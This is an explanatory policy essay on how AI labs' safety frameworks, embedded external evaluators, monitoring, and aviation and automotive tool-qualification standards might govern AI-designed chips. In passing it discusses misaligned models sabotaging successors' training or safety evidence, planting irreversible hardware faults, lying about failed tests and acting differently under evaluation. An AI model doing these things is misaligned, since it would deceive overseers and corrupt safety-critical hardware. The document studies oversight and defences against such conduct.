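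The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the speed would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

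This test is hard to apply to AI-designed chips. The doubling has to come substantially from automated research or engineering, and Anthropic lists extra compute among the causes that don't count. If AI-designed accelerators gave a company much more computing power for its money, one assessor could count the gain toward the threshold as automated engineering, while another could exclude it as extra compute.

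The policy also covers misaligned AI systems that could sabotage their developer's work, including the training of successor systems and the evidence about their safety. Anthropic recommends that developers show their models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, "which would generally mean unnoticed". Equating the two makes sense for software, where a company can usually undo a harmful change once it finds it. But a harmful change to a chip can be irreversible even after the company finds it, because it is in every copy the factory has made. For hardware, a company would therefore have to ask whether it would detect the change before tape-out, not just whether it would detect it at all.

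Anthropic names energy as a field where automated research could threaten international security, but for now its evaluations focus on AI research. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. If Anthropic designs its own chips, these logs will help oversee hardware work only if they include the work of its chip team and outside partners.

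OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model "High", and requires stronger security, if the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI says it would stop further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Better chips could help a company reach that speed, but a model that designed an excellent accelerator and could do little research on AI models would not count as "Critical".

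The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has levels for models that greatly speed up AI progress or automate the work of research teams. It extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models. *AlphaEvolve*'s small change to a TPU circuit would be far below either level. None of the three companies' thresholds mentions chip design.

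OpenAI is about to change its framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that examines every token a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Since 7 August, this monitoring has applied whenever its Astra model uses tools. That should include Astra operating chip-design software on OpenAI's systems, which would make the monitoring the company promise most likely to apply to hardware work.

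A 30-minute delay is short for chip design, where engineers can withdraw a change to the RTL for weeks or months. Google's cooling system would make six decisions in that time. But the monitor also has to detect subtle circuit errors, and a human reviewer who has read the agent's own explanation may not do much better. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that reviewers tend to accept an agent's account of its work, according to Help Net Security. A chip company could reduce this risk by having the reviewer examine the RTL and proof results before reading the explanation.

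### What outside assessors may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside researchers more access this autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

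Anthropic redacted so much of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of how far AI has sped up the company's research that readers have to take the conclusions partly on trust. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in general terms the evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, a reason that would also apply to most details of a new chip.

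In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations, each with a limited task.

Apollo Research's work is the most relevant to successor systems. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, looking at training, evaluations and internal use. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it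 independently.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's chip team used an unreleased model, the public would learn nothing about that model from Transluce's report.

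Critics think the assessors' access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

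The tasks that the OpenAI assessors have announced do not include chip and datacenter engineering. Apollo's study of internal use could include a model that edits RTL (chip design code), if OpenAI provides the records. METR's broader access at Anthropic might also let it examine engineering work. But these organisations specialise in the behaviour of AI models. They might discover that an agent had lied about a failed test, but would probably need verification engineers to find out whether the circuit was wrong.

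### How aviation and carmakers decide whether to trust a tool

Aircraft and car companies already have rules for software tools that can introduce errors into a safety-critical design. Aviation's DO-254, published in 2000 by the standards body RTCA, gives guidance on electronic hardware in aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way to meet its safety requirements. DO-254 grades hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. A company then assesses each tool roughly as follows:

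1. If someone or something independent checks the tool's output, the tool needs no further assessment.
2. If not, the company considers the hardware's level. Design tools need further assessment at levels A to C, and verification tools at levels A and B.
3. A relevant record of earlier use can be enough to justify trusting the tool.
4. Without such a record, the company has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it works correctly for its intended use. The requirements are strictest for design tools at levels A and B.

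The car industry's ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, combines two judgements about a tool. A company first decides whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related design, or fail to detect one. If so, the company estimates how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the error.

| Could a malfunction affect safety? | Confidence that the process would prevent or catch the error | Confidence level the tool needs |
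|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1, no qualification |
| Yes | High | 1, no qualification |
| Yes | Medium | 2, qualification |
| Yes | Low | 3, qualification, often by stricter methods |

The same tool can be acceptable for one task and not for another. Suppose a language model rewrites the 16-entry buffer in a car's braking chip. An error could affect safety, but the company can be highly confident of catching it if an independent equivalence checker compares the rewrite with a trusted original. The model then needs no qualification. If the same model designs a new buffer and writes its only tests, the company has little reason to be confident of catching an error, and the model falls into level 3.

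This approach should work well for AI design agents, because it lets a company rely on an independent check without understanding the model. A track record is much harder to rely on, because each new model has to build its own. If a tool has produced *n* independent results without an error, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. After 200 correct rewrites, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A chip team that checks 100 rewrites a month and replaces the model every two months can never bring that upper limit below 1.5%.

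A company could keep one version of the model for a whole project, but it would miss later improvements, and the supplier would have to keep that version available unchanged. After 16 months, the company would have 1,600 results, and if all were correct, the plausible error rate would be below about 0.2%. But this record would apply only to similar tasks, so a model that had safely rewritten hundreds of adders might still fail on a memory controller.

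Qualification by testing is also less reliable for a language model than for a conventional synthesis tool, because the model might behave differently when it is being tested. It can give different answers to the same request, and a small change in its instructions may alter its work. So for important circuits, checking every output is safer than qualifying the model.

Both standards apply this reasoning to equipment whose failure could injure people. An accelerator in a datacenter is not part of an aircraft or car, so its maker doesn't have to follow either standard. An AI developer could still write similar requirements into its contract with a chip supplier.

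### Proposals, and objections to them

A paper by Clymer and colleagues on autonomous AI development makes four recommendations for AI companies. By the time AI does most of a company's research and engineering, the company should still thoroughly understand how it trains its models and establishes that they are safe, and it should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse its computing power. By the time AI agents could rapidly improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities, the company should be telling its government quickly about new catastrophic risks, and its security should be strong enough to prevent theft of its critical software. These thresholds are not binding on any company. Clymer and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started then would not have them ready until after April 2027.

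All four recommendations were written with software in mind, but the first would be easy to extend to chips. Clymer and colleagues say companies should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI. For a chip, this could mean requiring an engineer who can explain the design to approve every assumption behind an important proof.

The Oxford and SaferAI researchers propose giving the public summary figures and giving a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, the full operational data. A chip company, for example, could publish how many AI-written changes its checks rejected and how many proofs never finished, and show the auditor the circuits themselves. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. Anthropic's policy suggests that it would probably be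 best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

A serious objection to some of these measures is that they take a lot of computing power or money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a task needs, according to Constantin. With a fixed number of chips, a company would get about 17% less work done (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2). That overhead comes from monitoring large models continuously, and keeping a record of AI-written changes to RTL should need much less computing power. Independent verification is expensive, though chip companies already pay for a good deal of it.

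Secrecy is harder to handle because several companies own parts of the design. OpenAI can't simply hand an assessor Broadcom's layout or TSMC's manufacturing recipe. Two-level disclosure would help only if every supplier agreed to give the auditor access or a law required it. An auditor holding several rivals' designs would also be an attractive target for spies. The auditor could reduce that danger by examining files on each company's premises and taking away only the conclusions.

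Companies worry that if they delay, a competitor may not wait. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not committing to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, because if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. The argument is stronger against a long pause than against a short review. Anthropic asks external reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. A 30-day review would add about 6% to a 16-month chip project if all other work stopped, and less if it took place during layout.

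Disclosure can also come too late to be useful. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI said assessors should allow time to fix problems before publishing them. A software repair may take days, but a chip that needs new masks can take months to replace. If an assessor waited for the replacement, other companies could keep training models on the chip without knowing it was faulty. An assessor could instead require the chipmaker to warn its customers immediately and leave the technical details until the replacement was ready.
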